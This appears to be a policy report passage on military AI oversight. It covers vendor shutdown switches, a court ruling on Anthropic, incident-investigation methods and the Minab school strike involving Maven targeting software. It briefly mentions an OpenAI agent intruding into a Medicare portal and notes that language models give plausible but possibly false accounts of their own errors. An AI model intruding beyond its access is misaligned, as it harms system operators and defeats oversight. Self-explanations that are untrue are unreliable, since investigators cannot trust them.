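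In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other law. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions.

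Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the definition. The majority's reading could apply well beyond AI. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), it would let the government designate a software company merely because the company can send out updates or suspend a customer who doesn't pay. No court has yet applied the law that way.

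On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work, but the September ruling doesn't bar it from working with the rest of the government.

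### The June withdrawal order

A week after Trump signed the memorandum against vendor shutdowns, his administration caused a vendor to shut down two models. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, citing national security risks. Anthropic disabled both, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Brennan Center (2026) described the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic presumably disabled the models for Americans too because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

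On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for releases, and report any malicious activity, according to a letter from the commerce secretary quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

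The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first major use of American export controls on AI models rather than chips or other hardware. The recall worked only because Anthropic ran the models or could reach the companies that did. If it had published the weights, people could have kept using their own copies whatever the government ordered.

Critics were more worried about the precedent. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the withdrawal was evidence that the administration's voluntary testing programme was really a system of compulsory approval. The foundation had also joined a brief supporting Anthropic in its court case. The Center for American Progress made a similar argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) about the framework for frontier models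 that the administration reportedly finalised in August but did not publish.

The withdrawal is consistent with NSPM-11 because the government ordered it. But an official who recalls a public model over a security risk may not know which military offices rely on the same service. Before issuing a recall, the Commerce Department would need to ask the Pentagon what would stop working.

### Should a vendor have a switch?

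The military case against a remote switch is strong. A vendor usually doesn't know what a system is doing at a given moment, so it could cut off a headquarters in the middle of an evacuation. It might also use the switch as leverage in a dispute over money or terms. Even if the vendor acts in good faith, an intruder who took over its controls could simultaneously disable every unit that relied on the model.

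The vendor may be the first to learn of a dangerous flaw, because it sees the model fail for thousands of customers and has engineers who can work out why. A commander with one copy of the model might take months to notice an error that the vendor could find in a day. OpenAI, for example, knew of its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal before the portal's operators did.

The vendor of a hosted model can often make the best estimate of the chance of a fault, but only the government knows how much a shutdown would harm the mission. This is a good reason to require the vendor to warn the government, and to let the government decide.

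The warning could still be wrong or self-serving. A vendor that fears lawsuits may exaggerate a flaw, and one that fears losing a contract may play it down. Officials need their own testers to try to reproduce the problem. They also need a replacement ready, or they will be tempted to ignore the warning. According to the White House, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. These agreements should make it easier to switch.

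The Anthropic case may discourage some safety warnings from vendors. The appeals court held that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term, while Judge Lin found that the Pentagon was punishing the company for its public criticism. A vendor that believes Judge Lin's account may hesitate to tell the Pentagon that a model is unfit for some task. Even if the appeals court is right, the vendor has to guess when a technical limit becomes a "manipulation" of its product. The Pentagon could reassure vendors by promising in its contracts not to treat a good-faith safety warning as evidence of supply-chain risk.

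### Notice and a deadline

One arrangement would require the vendor to notify a duty officer as soon as it found a dangerous flaw, and would require the government to decide by a deadline whether to continue, restrict or stop the system. The deadline should depend on how heavily the forces use it. Suppose a vendor learns that its model makes a serious error in about one task in 10,000, and the forces run 2,000 tasks a day. They can expect 0.2 serious errors a day, or one every five days. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one in *d* days is

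1 − e^(−0.2*d*)

| Time until a decision | Chance of at least one serious error |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3% |
| 24 hours | 18% |
| 72 hours | 45% |
| 7 days | 75% |

Under Senator Gillibrand's bill, a vendor could take seven days just to report dangerous behaviour by a model. In this example, the forces would probably have suffered a serious error before the government learned of the flaw. A decision within four hours is realistic only if the duty officer already has the authority to restrict the model and a list of the units that use it.

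Parts of such an arrangement exist, but the deadline for a decision does not appear in any published American rule.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| No company can disable a mission system without approval | Required by NSPM-11, through contracts or other means |
| The government tests each new version before use | In place for Claude Gov, according to the court record |
| The vendor reports malicious activity | Agreed by Anthropic in June 2026 |
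| The vendor reports concerning model behaviour within seven days | Proposed in Gillibrand's bill |
| The government decides by a deadline after a warning | An idea only |
| The vendor has a switch that needs an official's approval to work | An idea only, and possibly contrary to a strict reading of NSPM-11 |

A switch that needs two approvals would suit a model on the vendor's servers. The vendor would prepare the shutdown, and an official would release it with a separate key. This would guard against a hasty decision or a single stolen password, but not against a vendor determined to shut the model down, because the vendor could still turn off its own machines. On an isolated network, the government would have to shut the model down itself, and the vendor would only issue the warning and supply a corrected model.

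Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. Automatic shutdown would be reasonable for the flight-planning agent, provided planners can take over, because a few late deliveries do less harm than an overloaded aircraft. It would be a bad rule for software that helps a ship track incoming missiles, because an enemy could then disable the ship's defences by faking a warning and keeping the duty officer busy. That software should keep running until an official decides otherwise, and the crew should be told of the flaw in the meantime.

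## Investigating after an incident

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat runs down a fishing boat at night and kills two people. Its recognition software had labelled the fishing boat as a buoy, and the operator on shore had dismissed a collision warning. The navy can call its other boats back to port within the hour, but it cannot fix the problem until it knows why she dismissed the warning. She may have seen thirty false warnings on that watch and stopped reading them, but she would have good reason not to admit this if a prosecutor could use it against her.

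### Two investigations of one event

Armed forces often deal with this problem by running two investigations. A *safety investigation* aims only to prevent a recurrence, and its members usually cannot share what witnesses tell them with anyone who might punish those witnesses. An *accountability investigation* establishes what happened and who was responsible, and its results may support discipline, prosecution or compensation.

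The separation of investigation from blame is best established in civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide standard for investigating aircraft accidents. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and requires states to keep investigations apart from any proceedings about blame or liability. This is because witnesses may stop speaking openly to investigators if officials use their statements for other purposes. A state can still release a statement if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

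The US Air Force follows a similar principle, although the aviation convention does not cover military aircraft. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), a safety board can promise confidentiality to a reluctant witness. Nobody may then use the statement in a prosecution, reprimand or promotion decision, and a service member who does commits a military offence. A witness who lies loses the protection. The safety board gives its unprotected factual evidence to a separate accident investigation board. An expert who advises the safety board cannot advise a legal inquiry into the same accident.

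If the patrol boat had been an Air Force drone, both boards would have received its logs, but only the safety board could have promised the operator confidentiality for her explanation. That promise would cover only her statements, so the accident board could still use the logs to show that she dismissed the warning in under a second.

The Air Force allows investigators to promise witnesses confidentiality after accidents that involve aircraft, spacecraft, guided missiles, directed-energy weapons, nuclear safety or friendly fire. It does not normally allow such promises for accidents on the ground or afloat, or for lesser events it classes as "incidents" and "hazards". Senior safety officials can make exceptions, for instance when a critical witness to an accident with a complex system will not talk otherwise. But the same recognition software could run on a drone and on a boat, and a witness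 to the boat's accident might get no promise. Many AI near misses would also probably fall into the lesser classes. A rule based on the kind of software would suit AI better than one based on the kind of vehicle.

The protection also prevents families and reporters from checking whether the Air Force acted on the safety board's advice. They see only the accident board's report, because the privilege covers the safety board's analysis, conclusions and recommendations as well as the witnesses' statements. In 1984 the US Supreme Court called this privilege well recognised, according to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*.

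Britain relies more on a single inquiry. The Defence Accident Investigation Branch, part of the Defence Safety Authority, sends investigators to serious accidents in all three services. The authority is within the Ministry of Defence but outside the operational chain of command. Its head can then convene a service inquiry, a panel that can take evidence under oath but does not assign blame. Military courts generally cannot use a witness's evidence against that witness, except in a case about lying to the panel. The ministry usually publishes the report, including its recommendations, after removing names and secrets.

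One of these reports concerned a Watchkeeper, an Army surveillance drone that crashed in Wales in June 2018. The drone touched down, but its software did not register the landing and automatically began another circuit. A crew member who had seen it run onto the grass cut the engine. By then the drone was climbing, and it glided over a road and hit a tree. Because the ministry published the report, anyone who designs an emergency stop can learn from the crash.

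| Inquiry | Can officials use a witness's statement for discipline? | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, under Annex 13 | Only if a designated authority releases it | The final report, without names |
| US Air Force safety board | Not if the board promised confidentiality | Neither the analysis nor the recommendations |
| US Air Force accident board | Yes | A report on the facts, often with an opinion on the cause |
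| UK service inquiry | Generally not in military courts | A redacted report with recommendations |

Investigators can also learn from accidents without promising witnesses confidentiality. America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civilian crashes, makes no such promise. According to a U.S. Air Force pamphlet, the board can summon witnesses, who may bring a lawyer and need not incriminate themselves, and the relevant parts of their statements become public. American airlines have become very safe under this more open system. But the military has a stronger case for confidentiality, because commanders can punish their sailors, a power the board lacks.

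### From convening to follow-up

A senior officer from outside the patrol boat's unit should convene the inquiry and choose members who did not buy, approve or operate the boat. The convening officer must also consider whether anyone may have committed a crime. In the US Air Force, a criminal investigation takes precedence until investigators rule out a crime.

The vendor's engineers will probably understand the software best, but they also have an interest in defending it. Manufacturers have a limited role in aviation investigations. Under Annex 13, the countries where an aircraft was designed and built can each send a representative, with advisers from the manufacturer, while the investigating authority stays in charge. The Department of the Air Force also lets contractors help its safety boards, but the contractors may not keep notes that contain protected information, and the department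 does not release such information to a company's lawyers or public relations staff.

Investigators next need to secure the evidence. In the US Air Force, an interim board collects it until the full board takes over. After an AI failure, investigators need to copy the boat's memory before new data overwrites it, and have the vendor preserve the exact version of the model. Police may want the same memory card. ICAO suggests that a judicial official could accompany a flight recorder to the laboratory, so that investigators can read it quickly and the courts can still trust it. If investigators suspect sabotage, they must tell the security authorities at once.

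Investigators start by building a timeline, which can mislead them if the systems' clocks disagree. Suppose the boat's log shows a warning at 02:14:07 and the operator's console shows that she dismissed it at 02:14:05. The clocks must disagree, because she could not have dismissed the warning before it appeared. Until investigators measure the difference, they cannot tell whether she took one second or ten to dismiss it.

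After analysing the causes, the investigators write their findings, which should separate what they know from what they infer. For example, the log shows that the software labelled the boat as a buoy, but glare on the water may be only the best available explanation for the error. For accidents that attract wide attention, Annex 13 recommends publishing the established facts within 30 days. A navy could do the same on its own network, so that other crews need not wait a year for the full analysis.

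A recommendation needs an owner, a deadline and a way to tell whether it worked. "By 1 March, the programme office will reduce false warnings to fewer than two per watch" is therefore better than "Operators should be more vigilant". Somebody outside the unit then has to track each recommendation and see evidence before closing it. In civil aviation, a state that receives a recommendation has 90 days to explain what it will do or why it will do nothing. The House bill's annual report to Congress would summarise corrective actions, but the bill does not require a list of overdue ones, which an official would want when deciding whether to return the fleet to service.

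### The records an AI inquiry needs

| Record | What it could show about the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the other boats run the same software |
| Inputs and their dates | What the camera and radar picked up, and that the sea chart was two years old |
| Instructions | The mission orders, and standing instructions such as "keep course near buoys" |
| Outputs | The label "buoy", the chosen course and the collision warning |
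| Confidence values | A score of 0.91 for "buoy" and 0.07 for "boat" |
| What the operator saw and did | Whether the warning reached her screen, and when she dismissed it |
| Later changes | Any update, repair or new setting since the collision |

Systems often keep no record of what the operator saw. A boat's log may show that the software issued a warning, but a slow connection or another window on the screen could have kept the operator from seeing it. Investigators can treat a confidence score of 0.91 as a 91% chance that a label is right only if testers have checked that labels with that score are correct about 91% of the time.

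An airliner's flight data recorder keeps roughly the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed, height and the position of the controls. Large modern American airliners record at least 88 kinds. Engineers understand the physics of flight well enough to use these measurements to work out what the aircraft did and often why. They can learn less from an AI log. It can show that the model scored "buoy" higher than "boat", but nobody can calculate the reason from the scores. The flight recorder also has a casing that survives crashes and fires, while an AI log may be stored on a computer that loses power when the operator presses the emergency stop.

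An AI system's inputs also take up far more space than a flight recorder's data, 25 hours of which fit easily into one gigabyte. If the patrol boat has four cameras that each produce 5 megabits of video a second, it fills 9 gigabytes an hour, and forty boats would produce about 8.6 terabytes a day. A navy could keep the last day or two of video and save it permanently after any alarm, emergency stop or complaint. It would still lose the video of a failure that nobody noticed for a week, so it should keep the smaller records, such as labels and operator actions, for much longer.

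Both bills in Congress address records only in general terms. One section of the House Armed Services Committee's print would require a way to get "timely access" to logs, system data and information about the model. Another would track the version history of AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms, which would not normally include a boat's software. A third calls for "auditability, traceability, and accountability" in weapons and targeting software. The print does not specify which records to keep or for how long.

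Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill is stricter for the uses it labels high-consequence. It would require, before deployment, logs and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". The Pentagon would also have to document each system's known limitations, assumptions and ways of failing, which would let investigators see whether anyone had foreseen the failure. But this bill doesn't set a retention period either, and it doesn't create a body to investigate. The Pentagon would need to specify in its contracts which records to keep and for how long, because a vendor may hold the only copy.

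### Why a failure may not repeat

Investigators may not be able to reproduce a failure by feeding the recorded inputs back into the same model. Many general-purpose models choose each word partly at random. Computer chips that work in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. On the patrol boat, a camera image might reach the software a few milliseconds before the radar signal in one run and just after it in the next. Recording the random settings and the timing helps, but it does not always make two runs identical. An agent is even harder to replay because investigators must also restore the databases and tools it used to their state at the time of the incident.

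Suppose the boat's software makes the same mistake in 2% of runs with identical inputs. The chance that it does not make the mistake in one run is 0.98. If the runs are independent, the chance of no mistake in *n* runs is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake, investigators need 0.98ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

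*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

and they therefore need 149 runs. For any failure rate *p*, the formula is *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. A team that stops after 50 runs of the patrol boat's software has a 36% chance of never seeing the fault, and might wrongly blame the operator or a broken sensor. Even 149 clean runs would show only that the failure rate is probably below 2%, not that the software worked properly on the night.

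After reproducing the failure, investigators still have to find its cause. They can change one thing at a time, such as the old sea chart, and see whether the mistake disappears. If they test five suspected causes with 149 runs each, and none of the five matters, there is still about a 22% chance that the mistake will by luck not appear in at least one set of runs, making an irrelevant factor look like the cause. Using 228 runs for each factor cuts that chance to about 5%. On a test bench this may take only a few hours, provided the vendor still has the old version.

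Asking a language model why it made a mistake cannot replace these tests, because the model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused the mistake.

Replays also raise the legal question of whether they must be kept confidential. In the US Air Force, an animation made only from recorder data can go to the accident board, but one that includes the safety board's analysis is confidential. An AI replay doesn't fit clearly into either category, because it uses recorded inputs but investigators choose which ones to change. The services should decide how to classify replays before an accident, or lawyers for both sides will argue over whether the most useful evidence can be disclosed.

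### One root cause, or a failure of control

Investigators traditionally look for a cause by asking why something happened, then why that happened, until the answer seems basic enough. The boat hit the fishing vessel because nobody stopped it, and nobody stopped it because the operator dismissed a warning. An inquiry could easily end there, with a recommendation to retrain her.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators draw the whole *control structure*, which includes the machine, the people who direct it, and the organisations above them. Orders and limits pass down the structure, and information about results passes up. Investigators ask what each person or organisation was responsible for, what they did, what they believed at the time, and why their actions made sense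 to them. For software, they ask what inputs and design choices led to its output. Applied to the patrol boat, the method might produce the following analysis.

| Part of the structure | What it did | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition software | Labelled the fishing boat as a buoy | Its training images included few unlit wooden boats |
| Operator | Dismissed the warning | She had thirty false warnings that night and eight boats to watch |
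| Squadron commander | Doubled each operator's load from four boats to eight | Nobody sent him the number of false warnings |
| Programme office | Accepted the software | The tests took place in a harbour where every boat had lights |
| Vendor | Made the warnings more sensitive | An earlier version had missed two real hazards |

Retraining the operator would leave four of these problems in place, and her replacement would face the same thirty warnings. The table also shows that the number of false warnings did not reach the squadron commander, which an investigator tracing a simple chain of causes would probably miss. If he had known the number, he might not have doubled the load.

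Leveson and her colleagues applied this approach to a shootdown over northern Iraq. In April 1994 two US Air Force fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and destroyed them, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots' mistake was the obvious cause, but the helicopters were also transmitting the wrong identification code for the area because the Army crews did not know they had to change it, and the fighters and helicopters could not talk to each other by radio. Each service had adopted working habits that seemed sensible on their own but were dangerous when combined with the other's.

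The method takes more time and more interviews than a search for one cause, and it has no obvious stopping point. Two teams could draw different structures for the same accident. It can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody seems responsible, which is another reason to hold a separate accountability investigation. For AI failures the extra work is usually worthwhile, because the visible mistake often stems from a decision about data, testing or workload made months earlier.

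### The Port Shuaiba inquiry

Investigators can examine the actions of senior commanders only if those commanders let them. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, and killed six soldiers. The Army's inquiry is a recent example of a command investigating itself, though the attack was not an AI failure. The inquiry found that radar had not detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded. The report has nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them blank, according to the Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The readable parts recommend no discipline and offer little on how to prevent another such attack.

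An American official told reporters that the inquiry was meant to establish the facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach, WSOC-TV reported. Yet the investigators also judged the commanders, concluding that "every effort" had gone into preventing casualties. Some of the soldiers' sworn statements conflict with that conclusion, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). One soldier testified that the Army's regional command had told the unit that access to counter-drone equipment there "was not a priority", according to an ABC News story carried by KJLH.

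US Army Central, the regional command, opened the inquiry. Officers told the Associated Press that the generals who moved the unit to the port were following orders from that command and from Central Command above it. A command that investigates the results of its own orders will struggle to convince the people who were hurt that its findings are fair. The investigators may still have been unbiased, and the blank pages may contain criticism. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has called for an outside investigation. He has also filed a complaint with the Pentagon's inspector general, according to International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. The complaint alleges that a commanding general heard warnings about drones at least three times and dismissed them.

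Internal inquiries sometimes criticise senior officers, but their findings are of little use until someone makes sure that other bases act on them. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. KJLH reported that an internal investigation found the Army's regional command had turned down a request for more air defences months earlier. Two years after the attack, the Pentagon published a guide to protecting bases from drones with measures including netting and overhead cover. Less than three months after that, the command post at Port Shuaiba had concrete walls around it but no added protection overhead.

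### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American precedent for an independent AI board is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021 to study major cyber incidents. Its members came from government agencies and technology companies. They served part-time and had no power to demand documents.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's servers. The State Department had detected the intrusion because it paid Microsoft for extra logs that many other customers did not have. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a likely explanation for the theft of a crucial digital key without supporting evidence,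 and corrected it only after repeated questions from the board. Two months later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

The board showed that outsiders can challenge a powerful supplier's account even without legal powers. But it depended on cooperation that another company might refuse. Several members worked for Microsoft's competitors or customers, so some had to step aside from particular reviews. Biden's order had also called for the board to start with a study of the SolarWinds hack, a Russian intrusion into federal agencies, but the board never produced one.

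In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed all members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board's. The board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. It existed under an executive order rather than a law, so the administration could stop its work without Congress's consent.

### Command inquiries or an independent board

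A command can start an inquiry within hours. Its officers know the mission, already have most of the clearances they need, and can change orders the same day. Such an inquiry is enough for a minor failure with a clear cause. But the officer leading it may never have examined an AI model, and may have to question a decision by the person who writes his or her performance review.

A permanent board would investigate many AI failures and learn from each. It could notice that an Army drone and a Navy boat had failed in the same way, which two separate commands would probably miss. It would have less to lose from blaming a general, a programme office or a vendor. But it would arrive later, know less about local conditions, and need staff with clearance for the most secret programmes. Commanders might also tell it as little as possible.

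The House bill would put an official in charge of AI incidents, but that official could not investigate them well, because the investigation might cover the official's own decision to let a system keep running.

Britain's arrangement looks like the best starting point. Its investigators work inside the defence ministry, so they can see classified information, but they do not answer to the commanders they investigate. An American AI board modelled on it would need a basis in law, full-time staff, its own budget and the power to obtain records from vendors. It could take over when somebody dies, when a failure affects more than one service, or when the convening command's own orders are in question. Commands would investigate all other incidents. Each year, the board could re-examine a random sample of their inquiries to check how many had attributed the incident to the operator without looking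 for deeper causes.

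## The inquiry into the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab while children were in class. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American planners had prepared that day's strikes with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, so investigators have had to ask what part the software played.

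Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from anonymous officials who described parts of the Pentagon's internal inquiry to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's reconstruction in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, senior Pentagon staff intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon has not published the report.

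### What is established

The missile was American. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility.

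The building was visibly a school. According to Military Times, it stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that once belonged to the base, and had its own website. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls in 2018.

There is no final death toll. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and an expert told the United Nations Human Rights Council early on that at least 175 had died. The research group Airwars has published the names and ages of the dead, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, which lets others check its work.

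A fact-finding mission appointed by the Human Rights Council reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found no evidence of military use of the school and concluded that the United States had fired while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. This means the missiles hit where planners aimed them, but it does not show that the planners knew the building was a school.

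The mission's findings are not legally binding, and the State Department rejected them. The mission had no access to American records, and the U.S. government did not answer its three letters. The lawyer Gabor Rona wrote in Lawfare that the mission could have made a more convincing case (Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*).

### What Maven does

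The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The data-analysis company Palantir now builds the much broader Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion contract. In February 2024, after American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, Central Command said publicly for the first time that Maven's algorithms had helped pick targets for particular strikes, according to Airwars.

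Maven combines records of possible targets from analysts and databases with more than 150 other kinds of data on one screen. It helps planners rank the targets against the operation's aims and recommends weapons. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review the proposals before a crew launches a weapon. Staff used to spend hours drawing up a target list, but before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

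Anthropic's Claude model runs inside Maven, but published accounts disagree about what it does there. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. According to Military Times, Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts establishes what Claude did, if anything, with the record for Minab.

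No published account blames image recognition for the strike, and the site already had a military label when it entered Maven. The Pentagon accuracy figures that critics often cite therefore have little bearing on this case, even if they are still correct. Those figures, published in 2024, put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts.

### The reported chain of failures

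The error began in the military's main target database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes, according to The Decoder, and its automated replacement is years late. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a different tool that wasn't linked to the database. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

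Targeting staff relied on a satellite image that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, which commercial satellites had already photographed. Either the image was older than reported, or it was too poor to show them, or nobody looked closely. The Pentagon's report could settle which explanation is right. The answer affects the remedy, because newer images would not help staff who had no time to study them.

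Some officials may have known that the intelligence was old. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, the failure went beyond a note lost in the wrong tool, and the bypassed warnings would support the UN mission's finding of recklessness. American doctrine also includes target vetting, a separate check on the accuracy of target intelligence, but it is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command used it here.

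The schedule made every check harder. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners had only days to assess and approve those targets, according to The New Indian Express, and confidence that the site was military stayed high at every stage of review.

Several reviewers who all trust one record add much less protection than their number suggests. Suppose five people review a target, and each has an even chance of spotting an error from evidence of his or her own. All five would miss it with probability

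0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about once in 32 cases. If all five look only at the same outdated entry, they have nothing to spot, and all five will miss it nearly every time. The law of war tells attackers to presume that a school is civilian if they are in doubt, as Just Security notes, but the presumption is no help when nobody doubts.

Civilian-harm specialists might have provided separate evidence. They map schools, hospitals and homes around a target and propose less risky ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never required, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the error.

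Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where that expectation came from. These staff were trusting a check that nobody has shown Maven was built to run, which differs from the usual kind of automation bias.

### Old data or too much trust in software

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which looked like an ordinary human mistake in wartime. Former officials blamed people and old data in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But by September, people involved in the inquiry were citing overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

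According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no sign of a fault in the software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that military users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

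The explanations are compatible, because a wrong record explains why the school was on the list, and misplaced trust in Maven may help explain why nobody took it off. The September account deserves more weight on the second point because its sources had seen months of investigation, compared with days for the March sources. But everyone quoted has an interest in where the blame falls, since officers may prefer to blame software and a vendor will prefer to blame data.

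It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Planners working by hand could have used the same wrong database entry, and American forces have made similar mistakes in earlier wars. But they would probably have prepared fewer targets, and the school might not have been among those for the first day. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

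After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. The functions have already caught some anomalies, according to one person familiar with the work. That is encouraging, but nobody has published how many errors they catch or how many false alarms they raise. They also cannot detect a note stored in a tool that Maven does not take data from.

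A partly reliable checker could make reviewers less careful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and the checker flags 8 of them along with 50 sound ones. Staff who investigate all 58 flags will prevent eight bad strikes. But the other 942 targets will look cleared, and a hurried reviewer may skip them even though two are wrong. Planners need to know the checker's miss rate before they decide how much human review to drop.

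### Would Minab count as an AI incident?

The House bill's harm clause uses the word "causes", so it would apply if Maven caused the deaths, but Palantir could argue that an outdated record and human approval caused them. The limits clause would apply only if Maven had been approved for use only with recently verified data. The performance clause covers a system that degrades a mission, but Maven may have worked as designed. The bill's separate category for vulnerabilities and systemic issues fits better, since every command that uses Maven could have had outdated records and the same false expectation.

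Senator Gillibrand's bill would probably not require a report from any vendor, because nobody stole or tampered with a model and there is no evidence that one behaved deceptively or without authorisation. A vendor might have to report if, for example, Claude had invented evidence that the site was military. The bill's controls before deployment would matter more, because it treats lethal targeting as a high-consequence use. Officials would have had to document Maven's known limitations, and a plain statement that it did not check the age of intelligence might have corrected the staff's expectation that it did.

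The OECD's civilian definition of an AI incident includes indirect harm, so it would cover the Minab strike if Maven's speed or its users' trust in it contributed. A military rule could instead require a report whenever AI software handled the file of a wrongly struck target, whether or not the software contributed to the error. Investigators could then determine its role after the report was filed.

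### What a stop could have done

Switching Maven off on the morning of the strike would not have prevented it, because commanders had already approved the targets and someone would have had to stop the missiles themselves.

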